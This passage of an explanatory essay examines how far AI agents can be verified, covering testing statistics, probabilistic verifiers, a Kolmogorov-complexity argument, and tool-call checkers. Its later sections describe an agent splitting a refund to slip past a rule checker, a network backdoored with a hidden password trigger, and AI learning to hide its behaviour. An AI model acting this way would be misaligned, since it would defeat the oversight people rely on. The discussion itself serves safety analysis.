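| 1 in 100 | 461 | 0.5 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,605 | 5 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 77 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 53 days |

A tolerance ten times as strict requires ten times as many tests. Yao calls the range between a tolerance of about 0.01, which testing can verify, and 10⁻⁶, which safety requires, a "death valley". The number of tests grows 10,000-fold across this range, but there is no point at which testing suddenly fails. Raising confidence requires a much smaller increase, since going from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of tests.

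An agent that makes many decisions needs a very low error rate on each one. Yao calculates that an agent making 1,000 decisions per second with an error rate of one in a billion would fail about every 11.6 days. A developer can test complete tasks instead of single decisions, in which case 4,605 tasks without a failure rule out a failure rate above one task in 1,000. But long tasks take longer to test, and ruling out a rare disaster takes as many tests as it would with single decisions.

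The guarantee also requires test inputs from the same distribution as those in use, which makes edge cases a real problem. If a policy fails on one typical input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing the failure, but an attacker who knows the input can use it repeatedly. Yao also proves that for any fixed list of tests, some unsafe policy passes them all. Drawing new tests after the policy is final prevents anyone from fitting the policy to the list, but it doesn't help detect violations too rare to sample.

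### Verifiers that accept a small risk of error

Recent probabilistic verifiers combine sampling with the methods used for single networks. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw random inputs from the data and measure the network's confidence on each one and the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. With enough samples, they can bound the probability that a new input gets a confident answer that a small change to the input would overturn. The bound holds for all confidence thresholds and distances at once.

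The number of samples doesn't depend on the network's input size or training, because the method uses only the network's confidence in its answer on each sample and the distance to the nearest violation. For a violation rate of one in 1,000 and 99% statistical confidence, Blohm and colleagues' formula requires about 82,600 samples. That is 18 times as many as for a single confidence threshold and distance fixed in advance, but it covers all thresholds and distances together. Each sample still needs a local robustness check, either by a complete verifier, which may be too slow, or by an attack, which may miss the nearest violation.

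*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling inside the verifier. The method uses random inputs to estimate the range of values entering each neuron, then derives linear bounds on the output from these estimates, which are narrower than an ordinary verifier's safe ranges. It certifies a radius up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers do. It also gave answers with at least 99% confidence on competition problems that formal verifiers could not settle.

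These answers are weaker than proofs because random samples can miss the extreme values that a violation depends on, as they do in the random network with squared units. Sampling is therefore better suited to assessing the risk of accidents than the risk of attacks.

### A limit on description complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proposes a limit that would remain even with unlimited computing time. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the full list. Hasan encodes an input, the AI's output and the policy it must obey as a single string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies.

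The theorem applies to any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For all sufficiently large n, such a system can't prove the statement "P(x) holds and K(x) is greater than n" for any x. Suppose it could for n equal to one million. A program could go through all the proofs until it found one of a statement of this form, then print that x. The search instructions might take 10,000 bits, and specifying n would take about 20 more. The program would thus describe x in about 10,020 bits, even though the system had proved that x needs more than a million.

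The threshold here is a level of description complexity, not a clause density or a running time. Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can't prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain level. It therefore can't prove that a string x both exceeds that level and complies. The obstacle comes entirely from the claim about complexity, so the result doesn't make compliance itself hard to prove.

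Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow if a computer can check compliance. Suppose the policy is "the commanded speed is at most 30", and the record contains a camera image of ten million random-looking bits and a commanded speed of 25. The record is extremely complex, but proving that it complies only requires comparing 25 with 30. In general, if a program can decide whether a record complies, a formal system that can describe the program's steps can prove compliance for every record that complies.

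Hasan's remedy is a proof-carrying system, in which each output comes with a proof that it complies and the recipient only checks the proof. The theorem is a poor argument for this design, because if the formal system had no proof for some compliant outputs, those outputs could not come with one. A better argument is that checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it. The design also leaves finding the proof to the producer, who knows most about how the output was made.

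### Checking a language-model agent's actions against written rules

Nobody has equations that describe everything a language-model agent's actions may affect. But a developer can still place a checker between the model and its tools (the outside programs it uses to send email, change files or make payments). The checker compares each tool call with formal rules and blocks any call that breaks one. For example, if a rule forbids a shop's agent from issuing refunds above $100 without a manager's approval, the checker reads the refund amount and looks for an approval in the shop's database.

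If every call must pass through a correct checker, one can prove that the agent never issues a single refund above $100 without a recorded approval. The proof does not depend on analysing the language model, so it remains valid if the developer replaces the model with a more capable one. The time a check takes depends on the rule and the call, and for a rule like this it is a fraction of a second.

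The proof leaves much unspecified. The agent could split a $300 refund into three refunds of $100, each of which obeys the rule. The developer can close this gap by having the checker keep a running total for each customer, so that the specification covers calls over time instead of single calls. But the same person might use two accounts, and the checker can't tell whether an approval is genuine or whether the goods were faulty. A more capable agent may be better at finding such gaps, although the original theorem remains true.

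Checking a whole plan in advance can prevent some of these problems. If an agent submits 20 calls before making any of them, the checker can add up all the refunds. But later calls often depend on what earlier ones return, so the checker must either predict the results or consider every possible one. With two possible results per call, 20 calls allow about a million sequences of results. Predicting the results requires a world model, and the proof is then only as reliable as that model.

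### Who chooses the instance?

How hard an agent is to verify depends largely on whether its builder designs it to be verifiable. The worst-case theorems cover even the policies that are hardest to verify, but a builder can choose an easier one. In the ARCH robot benchmark, the standard and robust controllers were the same size and had the same task. The builders trained the robust one on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA's running time fell from 412 seconds to 2.3. A builder can also restrict the starting states, simplify the specification, or put a checker around a network that nobody can verify as a whole.

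An adversary can do the reverse. For example, they could make an agent misbehave only when its input contains a secret 256-bit password, and store only a cryptographic hash from which nobody can feasibly recover the password. A random test would trigger the misbehaviour with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷. A reviewer might notice the comparison with the hash in ordinary code, but it could be much harder to spot among the weights of a large network. Worst-case hardness is relevant here because the adversary has chosen the instance to be difficult.

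Most trained agents lie between these extremes, because ordinary training rewards good performance and is not designed to help or hinder verification. More capable AI could make verification harder if it learned to hide its behaviour, as Yao fears. It can also help developers, since AI systems already write long proofs about software that people had not managed to verify. Which effect is larger will depend partly on how much developers use AI to produce designs that come with proofs.

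Whether hard verification helps an adversary also depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator has to find a violation before it can reject an agent, an adversary gains by making violations hard to find. If the builder has to supply a proof that the regulator can check, the regulator rejects any policy that is too hard to verify, and an adversary can succeed only through gaps in the specification or the world model. But the regulator will also reject safe agents whose builders can't prove that they are safe.
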